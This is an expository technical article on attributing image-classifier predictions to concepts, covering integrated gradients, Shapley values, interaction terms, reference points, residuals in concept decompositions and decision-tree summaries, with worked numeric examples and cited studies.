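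The straight line is only one possible path, and other paths can divide the credit differently. In the "a and b" score, raising a fully before b would give all the credit to b, and the reverse order would give it all to a. Both divisions add up to 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with other paths that preserve the total. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that the straight line was uniquely justified, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove that integrated gradients is unique under several corrected sets of conditions, so the mathematical case for its division depends on accepting one of those sets.

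The amount of computation matters too. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 runs of the network. An exact Shapley calculation needs the score for every combination of present and absent concepts, which means 64 combinations for the six parts of the bird and more than a million for 20 parts.

### Effects that belong to a pair

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both assign 0.5 and 0.5 to "a and b" and to "a or b", although the two scores work in opposite ways. The difference disappears because these definitions have to divide every joint effect among single concepts. An interaction term leaves the joint effect with the pair:

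interaction of a and b = S(both) − S(a only) − S(b only) + S(neither)

This is the amount that the two concepts add together beyond what each adds alone. For the three scores it gives:

| Score | a alone | b alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The −1 in the last row corrects for counting the same evidence twice. A concept's Shapley value is its own effect plus half the interaction, so it follows from this table. It is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for "a and b" and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for "a or b".

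Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, extend the formula to groups of any size, using the Harsanyi dividend from game theory. They prove that the terms exactly reproduce the network's output for the original input and for every version of it with some parts masked. Their "concepts" are groups of input parts that act together, such as the words "take", "it" and "easy", which jointly suggest calming down. The arithmetic also applies to visual concepts, though these need not be groups of this kind.

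An exact explanation can require many terms. Six bird parts have 15 pairs and many larger groups, which makes 64 terms in total, including the score with nothing present. With 20 parts, the list would be unreadable if every term mattered. Ren and colleagues found that most terms were close to zero, and that 10 to 100 were usually enough to approximate the output. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same laboratory, proves that only relatively few terms can matter under three conditions. Very complex interactions must be absent, the network must become more confident as less of the input is hidden, and its confidence must not collapse when parts are missing.

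In the 2021 experiments, the interaction terms reproduce masked outputs with almost no error, while Shapley values and other methods have large errors. This result follows from the definition, so it isn't independent evidence that the terms are meaningful. A better test used mathematical functions whose true groups were known. The interaction method found all of these groups, and nearly all the groups in networks trained to imitate such functions.

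The row for "a or b" shows a remaining weakness, which is that a very simple rule takes three terms to describe, one of them negative. *Technical Report* (2025) therefore allows "or" terms alongside the "and" terms, so that a single "or" term with value 1 can describe the rule. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that an "or" term is an "and" term with present and absent exchanged. The shorter description is easier to read, but allowing "or" terms means the same score has more than one valid list of interactions.

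### Contributions from parts of a picture

Nobody can directly set the presence of "wing" to zero in a real photograph. One solution is to hide a region of the picture and run the network again. *Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses SAM, the predecessor of SAM2, to divide a picture into segments, and then calculates a Shapley value for each. These values divide the probability of the predicted class among the segments, based on how that probability changes when only some of them are visible.

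Sun and colleagues can't try every combination of segments, so they sample combinations at random. To save more time, they train a small substitute network for each picture. It takes a list of the visible segments and predicts the target network's output, using the target network's own final layer. The resulting values describe the substitute, so they are only as accurate for the target network as the substitute's predictions. They then show the user the highest-valued segments with the rest of the picture masked, but not the values.

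Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, reduce the computation differently. They divide each picture at three levels of detail, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, and group similar segments into concepts. To value a segment, they consider only combinations of its neighbours, meaning segments that touch it or belong to the same concept, and leave everything else visible. In one photograph of a jeep, the front window was the most important concept, with a value of 0.49. In another, where the window was out of sight, the body of the jeep was the most important.

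Limiting the calculation to neighbours breaks the guarantee that the values add up, so the 0.49 is not 49% of the score. It can also bring back the problem with removal. If two distant segments are interchangeable, as in "a or b", the method always leaves one visible when it values the other, so both get 0. The calculation assumes that distant segments hardly affect each other's contributions, which is least plausible when a network has several independent ways to recognise an object.

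Their experiments give some idea of how much the definition matters in practice. The researchers ranked the concepts of 20 ImageNet classes using neighbour Shapley values, ordinary sampled Shapley values and simple removal, then removed the highest-ranked concepts from the pictures. With one concept removed, the network's accuracy was between 34% and 35% for all three methods. With five removed, it was 4.7%, 5.9% and 8.4% respectively. The methods were therefore about equally good at finding the leading concept and differed more further down the list. This tests only the order of the concepts, and two methods can agree on the order while assigning very different amounts to each concept.

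*ConEx*, the 2026 method that links pixels to concepts, uses a version of removal. Elisha and colleagues first make a map of a concept's presence by comparing the network's activations with the concept vector. They then set the pixels to zero wherever the presence is above its average, and calculate

contribution = (probability before − probability after) ÷ probability before

If hiding the beak lowers the probability of "bird" from 90% to 60%, the beak's value is one third, the relative drop in probability. Keeping the presence map separate from the contribution is a strength because a viewer can see when the network detected a concept whose removal made no difference. The final heatmap combines the two with relevance propagation, which a later section explains.

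Because the values come from removing concepts, two essential concepts can each get nearly 1, and two interchangeable ones can each get nearly 0. Hiding a region also removes everything in it. For the paper's concept "yellow beak", blacking out the beak removes its colour, its shape and the beak itself, so the drop in probability can't show which of them mattered.

The size of the hidden region also affects the result. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey patches of different sizes over a picture, only the larger patches identified the main subject. A small patch may leave enough of an object visible for the network to recognise it, as in the "a or b" case.

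### The reference point

Hiding a region means replacing it with something else, and the choice of replacement can change every number in the report. More generally, a contribution is always relative to a reference point, the state that counts as "concept absent". Sundararajan and colleagues compare this to how people blame a cause for an outcome by imagining what would have happened without it. For image networks, they suggest a black image as the reference point and advise researchers to check that the network gives it a score near zero.

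That check failed in a study of breast ultrasound. Kong, Gong and Wang (2024), in *LCE*, adapted *Explain Any Concept* to medical scans and at first hid segments by making them black. The network gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of being benign. Benign tumours look like dark patches on a scan, so blacking out a segment could add evidence of a benign tumour as well as remove evidence.

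Suppose the network gives a complete scan a 98% probability of being benign. The Shapley values must add up to the difference between this probability and the one for the black image, which is only 2 percentage points, so even the segment a doctor would consider decisive could have a value near zero. Kong and colleagues replaced the black with random pixels that had the same average brightness and variation as the scans. This avoids the resemblance to a tumour, although random noise is also unlike anything in a normal scan.

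There are many other ways to represent absence. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* uses a white image when it scores activations. Other researchers set the concepts' presence to zero inside the network, which avoids editing the picture but may produce activations that no real picture would. Ren and colleagues start from the average value of each input and adjust it slightly to shorten the list of interactions. A shorter list is easier to read, but it isn't evidence that the adjusted values represent absence better. Ren and colleagues describe the best choice of reference as an open problem.

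The simple scores show how much depends on it. Suppose that the reference is a presence of 0.5 for both concepts instead of 0:

- For 2a + b, the contributions fall from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0.5.
- For max(0, a + b − 1), each concept now adds 0.5 without the other's help, so the interaction falls from 1 to 0.
- For min(1, a + b), the score is already 1 at the reference point, so there is nothing left to divide and all contributions are 0.

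A concept's typical presence is also a valid reference point, but contributions measured from it explain why this picture scored higher or lower than a typical one. If every bird photograph showed a head equally clearly, the head would contribute nothing, however much the network's score depended on it. A wing that was less visible than usual would have a negative contribution, even though wings raise the "bird" score.

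### Score, probability or margin

A report also has to specify which number it divides among the concepts. Chen and colleagues divide the score before softmax, while Sun and colleagues divide the probability. This choice can greatly change how important a concept appears. Suppose the wing supplies 2 of the 5 points for "bird" in the earlier example, where "cat" scored 2. Without the wing, the probability of "bird" drops from 95% to 73%. If "bird" had scored 10, losing the same 2 points would lower the probability from 99.97% to 99.75%. The wing contributes equally to the score in both cases, but it barely changes the probability when that probability is already close to 100%.

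A concept's contribution to one class's score doesn't show whether the concept also raised the scores of other classes. If fur adds 2 points to both the "cat" and "dog" scores, it doesn't help separate cats from dogs. In an example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), a Grad-CAM heatmap based on the "tiger cat" score also highlighted a boxer dog in the same picture. The paper proves that using the probability instead amounts to subtracting the heatmaps of the other classes, which removes the highlight on the dog.

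Researchers disagree about whether to explain the score or the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for the probability, because training normally adjusts a network to produce the right probabilities rather than particular scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods gave considerably different results for the two, and that explaining the score located the relevant pixels better. Locating pixels well is a reasonable goal for a heatmap, but it doesn't establish which number to divide among concepts.

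A third option is the margin, which is the score of one class minus the score of another. In the example with the bird and the cat, it is 5 − 2 = 3. The margin keeps the comparison between classes without the flattening effect of softmax. With only two classes, it equals the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which Ren and colleagues divide.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, July 2026) applies this idea to visual concepts. It uses non-negative factorisation to find ten concepts for a class in the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, then divides the margin among them with integrated gradients, using the absence of all ten concepts as the reference point. A positive contribution favours the first class, and a negative one favours the second. Because integrated gradients preserves sums and differences, a concept's contribution to the margin is its contribution to the first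 class's score minus its contribution to the second's.

The main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, two breeds that the network often confuses. One of the concepts taken from beagle images strongly favoured "foxhound". A ranking for "beagle" alone would list this concept as relevant but omit its effect on the foxhound score. Another concept was important for recognising beagles in general but much less so for telling them from foxhounds. Several concepts raised both scores, so their effects largely cancelled out, presumably because they represent features that hounds share. In the comparison with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle".

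Visser and colleagues checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two concepts their method ranked highest changed the margin in the expected direction more than removing two random ones. The researchers advise caution in using the exact size of a contribution, because the concepts reproduce the activations imperfectly, and place more trust in its rank and sign.

Contrasting two classes can also fix an explanation that fails when it considers only one. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* collected image crops to represent the main concepts of "Alaskan Malamute" and showed them to the network together. The network assigned a probability of 0.42 to "Siberian Husky" and only 0.26 to "Alaskan Malamute". When the researchers instead selected concepts that separated the two breeds, the probability of "Alaskan Malamute" rose to 0.81. This method selects concepts and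 doesn't divide the margin among them, but the result confirms that the features most typical of a class may not be the ones that distinguish it from its nearest rival.

### Percentages and negative contributions

Once contributions can be negative, percentages become treacherous. Suppose that in a picture of a bird the head contributes +6 to the score, the wing +2 and an indoor background −5, for a total of 3. There are at least three ways to turn these numbers into percentages:

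| Concept | Contribution | Share of the total | Share of all sizes, ignoring signs | Share of the positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +6 | 200% | 46% | 75% |
| Wing | +2 | 67% | 15% | 25% |
| Background | −5 | −167% | 38% | – |

The shares of the total add up to 100%, but a 200% share for the head is hard to interpret. The shares also become unstable when positive and negative evidence nearly cancel. If the background contributed −7.9, the total would be 0.1 and the head's share would be 6,000%, even though the head's contribution hadn't changed.

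Ignoring the signs gives tidier numbers but makes the background look like a reason for choosing "bird". Ancona and colleagues reject absolute values for this reason. They also found that the networks they tested did use negative evidence, contrary to the assumption behind some methods. Leaving out the negative part, as in the last column, hides both the background and how close the result was.

Published methods do not always account for negative contributions. In their paper on neighbour Shapley values, Li, Kuang and colleagues divide the scores of the leading concepts by their sum and treat the results as probabilities. That works only if all of those scores are positive, but Shapley values can be negative, as the paper's own heatmaps show. Ren and colleagues measure how much of an output their interactions explain by adding up absolute values. Two large terms that cancel therefore count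 as explaining much of the output, even if together they barely change it.

The bird report avoids the difficulty only because its method allowed no negative weights. When contributions can be positive or negative, it is safer to give them in units of the score, along with the score at the reference point and the final score. In the example, that means listing +6, +2 and −5 and stating that they raised the score from, say, 1 to 4. A reader can then see that the head was the strongest evidence for "bird" and that the background cancelled most of the head's contribution.

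## Splitting a linear score, and the part left over

The four definitions of a contribution agree when the score is a weighted sum of activations, as it is in the last layer of many CNNs. This makes it easy to divide the score among filters. Explaining the score by concept requires dividing it among concepts such as hedges, sofas or wings, and there is more than one way to turn a sum over filters into a sum over concepts.

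In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) rebuild the weights for a class from concept vectors and keep the part that doesn't fit as a separate entry, the residual. Their explanations therefore include the remainder that the bird report lacks.

### From class weights to contributions

Let w be the list of weights for one class, with an entry for each filter, and let a be the list of average activations for one image. Then

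score = w·a + constant

where w·a means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A concept vector has as many entries as w, so a sum of concept vectors can approximate w. The method has four steps:

1. Train a vector for each concept. Zhou and colleagues used the objects and parts in Broden that had at least 10 images, which gave them 660 concepts. For each one, they trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the activations at a single position, then centred the classifier's weights and scaled them to length 1.
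2. Find the concept vector that comes closest to w when multiplied by a positive number.
3. Add the vector that most reduces the remaining error. Recalculate all the multipliers by least squares, keep them positive, and repeat until the list is long enough.
4. Multiply each part of the sum by the image's activations.

The second and third steps produce

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

where each q is a concept vector, each s is its multiplier, and r is what remains. Least squares picks the multipliers that make r as short as possible. The fourth step then divides the score:

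score = s₁(q₁·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a + constant

The first concept's contribution is s₁(q₁·a), where q₁·a measures the concept's presence in the image and s₁ is its weight in this explanation. The residual is r·a. The contributions and the residual always add up to the exact score, even when a poor set of concepts divides it poorly.

The same calculation gives each concept a heatmap. Because a is an average over positions, a researcher can multiply the concept's part of the sum by the activations at each position, and the average of the results is the concept's contribution. The heatmaps of all the concepts and the residual add up to the single heatmap for the class.

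Unlike the contributions, which are specific to one image, the multipliers describe a whole class. Zhou and colleagues used them to compare networks that had learned the same scene categories. For "shoe shop", the concept "shoe" was important in all the networks, but "boot" and "price tag" were also important in VGG16, a CNN with 16 layers of weights, and "glass" and "check-in desk" were in AlexNet.

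When a network has several nonlinear layers after the last feature maps, no fixed w exists, and Zhou and colleagues use the averaged gradients from Grad-CAM instead. These gradients differ from image to image, so the method has to choose new concepts each time.

### The same score, divided differently

Take a layer with three filters and the class "bedroom", with weights w = (3, 2, 1) and a constant of 0. An image has average activations a = (2, 1, 4), so its score is 6 + 2 + 4 = 12. Suppose that the list contains two concepts, "bed" with the vector (1, 0, 0) and "lamp" with (0, 1, 0). (These vectors skip the centring to keep the numbers simple.) The best approximation is

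(3, 2, 1) = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1)

Bed contributes 3 × 2 = 6, lamp contributes 2 × 1 = 2, and the residual is 1 × 4 = 4.

Suppose "lamp" is replaced with "pillow", whose vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). This vector points partly in the direction of "bed", as one might expect, since beds and pillows usually appear together. The multipliers become 1.5 for bed and 2.5 for pillow. Bed then contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3, and pillow contributes 2.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = 5. The residual is still 4. Bed's share of the score has fallen from 50% to 25%, even though the network, the image and the vector for "bed" are unchanged.

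| Concepts on the list | Bed | Lamp | Pillow | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed and lamp | 6 | 2 | – | 4 | 12 |
| Bed and pillow | 3 | – | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Lamp and pillow, with negative multipliers allowed | – | −2 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

Every row adds up correctly, and the residual gives no reason to prefer one row to another. If all three concepts were available, the greedy procedure would choose pillow first, because its vector is closest to w, and then bed. Adding lamp could not reduce the error further, so lamp would not appear in the report. A reader might conclude that lamps don't matter to the network, even though the second filter, which "lamp" matches perfectly, supplies 2 points of the score.

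Concept vectors often overlap. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes this to training each vector separately on data in which the concepts occur together, and Zhou and colleagues also train their detectors separately. *ICON decomposition* cites an example from celebrity portraits, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The vectors for the two point in nearly the same direction, so moving a generated face along the "necktie" direction also tends to add a moustache.

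The labelled images affect the explanation as much as the list of concept names does. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier twice, using labels from two different parts of Broden and a simpler method that predicts the network's answer directly from the labels. The leading concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one set of labels, and plaything and road with the other.

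They also trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, one on each set of images. Most of the vectors detected their concept well, but the average similarity between a concept's two vectors was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two researchers could therefore each have a working detector for "box" and still get different contributions for it.

One remedy would be to require perpendicular vectors. Each multiplier would then depend only on w and the concept's own vector, so adding or removing other concepts wouldn't change it. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, search for the perpendicular groups of directions that matter most to the prediction. For the class "basketball", they found groups that seem to represent the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball,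 though a person still has to name the groups. In a test that removed the patches of a picture each group marked as relevant, their groups scored 2.16 on seven scene classes, against 2.57 for Zhou and colleagues' concepts (lower is better). The difference is about the size of the reported error, which is up to 0.40.

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, take the opposite view. They point out that nothing in ordinary training makes a network store different concepts in perpendicular directions, and they report that a perpendicular version of their method was less faithful to the network. Making the vectors for "bed" and "pillow" perpendicular would stabilise the numbers, but one of the vectors would no longer represent the concept it is named after.

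### What a large residual means

In Zhou and colleagues' main example, a network recognises a picture as a topiary garden. The report is:

| Entry | Share of the score |
|---|---|
| Hedge | 20.99% |
| Palm | 7.57% |
| Tail | 6.60% |
| Brush | 5.72% |
| Sculpture | 5.17% |
| Sheep | 4.53% |
| Flower | 3.44% |
| Residual | 45.97% |

"Tail" and "sheep" look odd, though gardeners often clip topiary into animal shapes. The residual is more than twice as large as the leading concept. If the report omitted it and rescaled the rest to 100%, as the bird report in effect does, "hedge" would rise to 39%, and the explanation would look far more complete than it is.

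This picture is not unusual. For ResNet50 on scenes, Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% and conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the concepts. They do not say whether the percentage is the residual's share of the score, r·a, or the length of r relative to w. The two can differ considerably. In the bedroom example, the residual supplies 4 of 12 points, or 33% of the score, but r is 27% as long as w. If an image did not activate the third filter, the residual would add nothing to the score, although r would be the same.

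The leftover can make up a large share of the class weights and still lower the score. Vielhaben and colleagues divided a score for "police van" among concepts, each a group of directions, and a leftover perpendicular to all of them. They chose the number of concepts so that the leftover made up half of the class weights, measured by squared length. In one photograph, the leftover covered mainly the background and its net contribution was negative, while all the concepts contributed positively.

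A large residual has at least three possible causes. The simplest is a missing concept. Zhou and colleagues used only objects and parts, so their concept set has no entry for the texture of clipped leaves. If the network responds to that texture, some of the evidence may go to "hedge" and the rest to the residual. Adding a "leaf texture" vector would probably shrink the residual, but that alone wouldn't prove that the network uses leaf texture, because any vector that points even slightly in the direction of r shortens it. In a layer with 512 filters, 512 independent vectors with freely chosen signs would leave no residual, whatever they represented. A fair test therefore has to compare the new concept with random vectors.

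Zhou and colleagues warn that the residual may not approach zero however many concepts they add, because a decision can depend on features that match no natural human concept. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) found a similar limit when it rebuilt directions in CLIP's weights from named concepts. The paper suggests that some of these directions partly encode "noisy" information that no human concept matches.

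The third cause is a poor vector for a concept on the list. Suppose a class depends only on hedges, hedges activate only the first of two filters, and w = (3, 0). With the correct vector, (1, 0), there is no residual. With a slightly wrong vector, (0.8, 0.6), the best multiplier is 2.4. For an image with activations (2, 0), the hedge contributes 3.84 of the 6 points and the residual is 2.16. More than a third of the score is unexplained, even though the list contains the only concept the class depends on.

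Some of the vectors are probably poor. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how easily a linear classifier could learn scene classes and the concepts used to explain them. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, at least one of the five leading concepts from Zhou and colleagues' method was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", all five (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were harder. If screen doors are hard to detect from a network's features, the network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by them. But a concept can be hard to learn because it is small or rare in the labelled pictures, so the result casts doubt on the vectors but does not show that the network ignores the objects.

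Doumanoglou and colleagues try to keep this kind of error separate. They split the difference between an image's score and the score of an artificial reference point, where the prediction is uncertain, into four terms: one for the concepts in the image, one for those in the reference point, a correction for imperfectly learned vectors, and a residual. A reader can then tell how much of the difference comes from imperfect vectors, which better training might fix.

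A longer list of concepts reduces the residual but makes the report harder to use. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the concepts present in a picture when the list had 8 entries, and 57% when it had 32. Most participants preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts.

### Evidence against a class

Zhou and colleagues allow only positive multipliers because they consider the absence of a concept harder to understand than its presence. This keeps reports readable, but a network can also learn that a stove makes "bedroom" less likely. Suppose the weights for "bedroom" are (3, −2), with "bed" at (1, 0) and "stove" at (0, 1), and an image has activations (2, 1.5). The score is 6 − 3 = 3. If negative multipliers were also allowed, the report would list bed at +6 and stove at −3, with no residual. With positive multipliers only,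 it lists bed at +6 and puts the evidence against the class in a residual of −3, which nobody can interpret.

A concept with a positive multiplier can still make a negative contribution. Concept vectors usually have some negative entries, so q·a can be negative for an image whose activations point away from the concept. A report can therefore show that a missing bed counted against "bedroom", but not that a visible stove did.

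The rule also affects which concepts appear. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) places several explanation methods in a common framework and finds that the concepts selected with the positive-only rule generally do not overlap with those selected without it. One likely reason is that a method that cannot subtract "stove" instead selects a concept whose vector happens to point the other way. A related effect appears in the bedroom table, where the best approximation using "lamp" and "pillow" subtracts lamp. Under the positive-only rule, lamp disappears, pillow's contribution drops from 10 to 6.8, and the residual rises from 4 to 5.2.

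*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) allows negative weights and then studies what is left. It doesn't use concept vectors. Instead, it takes labels that state whether each concept is present in a picture, and proceeds in two stages:

1. Train a linear model to predict the network's chosen class from the labels alone, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.
2. Keep that model fixed, and add a second one that uses the network's own features, compressed into a small number of new features.

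The order is essential because, if both models trained together, the second could copy the network's last layer and the labels would contribute nothing. But the order also favours the labels, because it credits them with any information they share with the features.

Ramaswamy and colleagues first applied this to a network that separates indoor from outdoor scenes. Six concepts were enough to match 95.7% of its predictions. Sky (weight +2.14), tree (+1.44) and building (+0.87) counted towards "outdoor", and floor (−1.59), wall (−1.32) and ceiling (−0.61) counted against it. Even a model using all of the network's features matched only 97.7%, because the test pictures came from a different collection from the network's training data.

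The labels did much worse with 16 scene categories. They matched 46.2% of the predictions, against an upper limit of 78.0%, and were never right for seven categories. The negative weights were still informative. For example, sky counted against "shopping and dining", and a bed counted against "workplace". Adding eight compressed features to the labels raised the match above 75%.

The researchers then examined the pictures that most strongly activated these extra features. With four features, one responded to castle-like buildings, and another had its lowest values for pictures of people eating. With eight, some seemed to represent shop windows and golf courses. These look like missing concepts that someone could label and add to the list. With only one or two features, the pictures had no clear theme, perhaps because each feature had to combine several concepts. For the full set of 365 scenes,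 it took 64 features to match just over 70% of the predictions.

A small number of leftover features can account for a large share of a network's predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues also analysed a network designed to recognise birds from 112 labelled attributes, such as throat colour. Those attributes alone matched only 29.4% of its predictions, and adding eight features raised this above 80%. They warn against treating such a network as interpretable just because the leftover part is compact.

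*ELUDE*'s percentages also aren't comparable with Zhou and colleagues' residual, because *ELUDE* counts matching predictions, whereas Zhou and colleagues divide a score. *ELUDE* also cites the 65.9% as the part of the network that the earlier method explains, when it is the part left over. The idea of keeping named and unnamed evidence apart has since spread beyond vision, for instance to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), whose model adds up known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual.

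### Recovering accuracy instead of a score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how sufficient a set of concepts is for a whole dataset. They call this completeness, a word with a different meaning in the previous section, where it meant that contributions add up to a difference in score. To calculate it, they reduce each part of an image to a list of its similarities to the concept vectors and discard the low values. They then train a small network to turn these lists into activations from which the remaining layers of the target network, left unchanged, can predict the right class. Finally, they check how often the prediction is correct:

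completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

Their animal classifier had 50 classes and an accuracy of 90%, and guessing would be right 2% of the time. If a set of concepts recovered an accuracy of 46%, its completeness would be (46 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 0.5.

This can differ greatly from the residual of a single score. Suppose "bird" scores 10 and "cat" scores 3, and the concepts contribute 4 and 1 of those points. The residual for "bird" is 60%, but "bird" still scores higher than "cat" on the concepts alone. If every picture were like this, the concepts would recover all of the accuracy. Now suppose "bird" scores 10 and "cat" scores 9.5, and the concepts contribute 9 and 9.2 of those points. The residual for "bird" is only 10%, but "cat" scores higher on the concepts alone.

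High completeness also doesn't show that the network uses the concepts as their names suggest. The small network can use anything in the similarity lists that helps predict the class, and a large enough set of meaningless directions could preserve most of the information. Yeh and colleagues therefore add a term to their search that rewards concepts whose most similar image patches resemble one another. Completeness is also based on accuracy measured against the true labels, so predictions made from the concepts could be as accurate as the network's but wrong on different pictures.

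An extreme case shows why they evaluate concepts as a set. Suppose a network answers "yes" if an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is independently present half the time. Knowing all but one of the concepts doesn't help predict the answer, because the last one always decides it. The set without the last concept therefore has a completeness of 0, and adding that concept raises it to 1.

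Yeh and colleagues divide completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, calculated for completeness instead of a prediction score, and call the result ConceptSHAP. In the odd-number example, all the concepts get equal credit. A per-class version uses only the images of one class. For the animal classifier, a concept whose closest patches showed grass was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which often appear on grass in the photographs.

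A ConceptSHAP value is a share of recovered accuracy, so a concept with a higher value can have a smaller effect on a prediction. Yeh and colleagues found an example in a CNN that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One concept represented direct criticism of the film, and another milder negativity, with words such as "not" and "even". Adding phrases typical of direct criticism to the reviews lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding phrases typical of milder negativity lowered it only to 0.364. But the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 against 0.280. The researchers suggest that it helps explain weakly negative reviews, which the other concept explains poorly.

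## Tracing contributions through nonlinear layers

A network such as VGG16 has several nonlinear layers after its last feature maps, so the weights that connect its filters to a class depend on the image.

### Linear around one image

A ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Once an image has determined which ReLUs are open and which are closed, the rest of the calculation consists only of multiplying and adding. The score is then

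y = g·x + b

where x lists the activations in the chosen layer, g has one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The weights are the gradient, meaning the rates at which the score changes with each activation, and b is whatever remains, y − g·x. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives gradient times presence, one of the four definitions of a contribution.

Suppose a small network has one filter for heads, with activation h, and one for wings, with activation w, and computes the "bird" score as

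y = ReLU(2h − w) + ReLU(3w − h − 1)

The weights and the constant then depend on the picture:

| Picture | h, w | g | Head | Wing | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing bird | 3, 1 | (2, −1) | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Bird with wings half open | 2, 2 | (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Flying bird | 1, 3 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 9 | −1 | 7 |

For the standing bird, only the ReLU with a positive weight on heads is active, so the score is 2h − w. For the flying bird, only the ReLU with a positive weight on wings is active, so the score is 3w − h − 1. For the bird with half-open wings, both are active, so the score is the sum of these two expressions, h + 2w − 1.

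The weights change abruptly when a ReLU opens or closes, although the score does not. With h = 1 and w = 1.9, the head contributes +1 and the score is 3.8. If w rises to 2.1, one ReLU closes and the head's contribution becomes −1, while the score rises only to 4.3. The head could therefore count for "bird" in one photograph and against it in a nearly identical one.

The constant b is the part of the score that isn't attributed to any concept. It combines the effects of constants inside the network that reach the score through open ReLUs, so it changes from image to image. It can differ from the score the network would give if every concept were absent. For the flying bird, b is −1, but with h = w = 0, both ReLUs are closed and the score is 0. The bird's head and wing therefore contribute 8 points in total, although its score is only 7 points higher than that of an empty picture.

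In an extreme case, the constant term makes up the whole score. A network can compute the earlier "a or b" score, min(1, a + b), as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). When both concepts are fully present, the ReLU outputs zero, so both weights are zero and the constant is 1. A report that listed only the concepts' contributions would then show only zeros, and rescaling them to total 100% would require dividing by zero.

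### Merging pictures into a decision tree

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, used this local formula to explain scores by object part. They trained each network with the filter loss and assigned each filter in the top convolutional layer to a part of the animal. For a given picture, they multiplied each filter's activation by its weight, then added up the results for each part. In one illustration, a head filter contributes 2.32% and a feet filter 0.72%.

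They simplify the calculation by reducing each feature map to a single activation and averaging the gradients over all its positions, which makes the formula approximate. Suppose a filter has an activation of 1 at the bird's head and 0 elsewhere. If the gradient is 4 at the head and averages 1 over the whole map, the filter contributes 4, but the simplified formula gives 1. They also rescale the weights for each picture to length 1 and divide the score and b by the same number. The shares within a picture stay the same, but contributions to different pictures are no longer in the same units.

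A separate list of weights for every photograph would not reveal how the network usually recognises a bird. Zhang and colleagues therefore group pictures with similar weights into what they call decision modes:

1. Give each training picture of the animal its own node, directly below the root of the tree.
2. Merge two nodes into a shared mode, and keep the originals as branches below it. The mode's weights follow the average direction of its pictures' gradients, and a fitting step switches off unimportant filters.
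3. Repeat, each time choosing the merger that best balances two aims: telling the animal from other images, and using few modes.
4. Stop when no merger improves the balance.

The finished tree runs from a few general modes near the root to leaves that each describe one picture. To explain a new picture, the method starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch whose weights are closest in direction to the picture's gradient. A user who wants a short explanation can stop near the root, where one mode might cover standing birds and another flying ones.

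Zhang and colleagues tested explanations from different levels of the tree. The table gives their results for VGG16, averaged over six kinds of animal, on PASCAL VOC Part, a collection of photographs with labelled body parts.

| Level of the tree | Average number of nodes | Match with filter contributions | Classification accuracy | Average error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | – | 95.4% | – |
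| 2nd layer | 3.8 | 0.22 | 94.2% | 5.2% |
| 5th layer | 25.7 | 0.30 | 91.0% | 6.6% |
| 10th layer | 59.0 | 0.36 | 90.1% | 7.0% |
| 50th layer | 219.5 | 0.53 | 89.8% | 5.1% |
| 100th layer | 361.5 | 0.67 | 89.4% | 3.5% |
| Leaves | One per picture | 1.00 | 88.2% | 0% |

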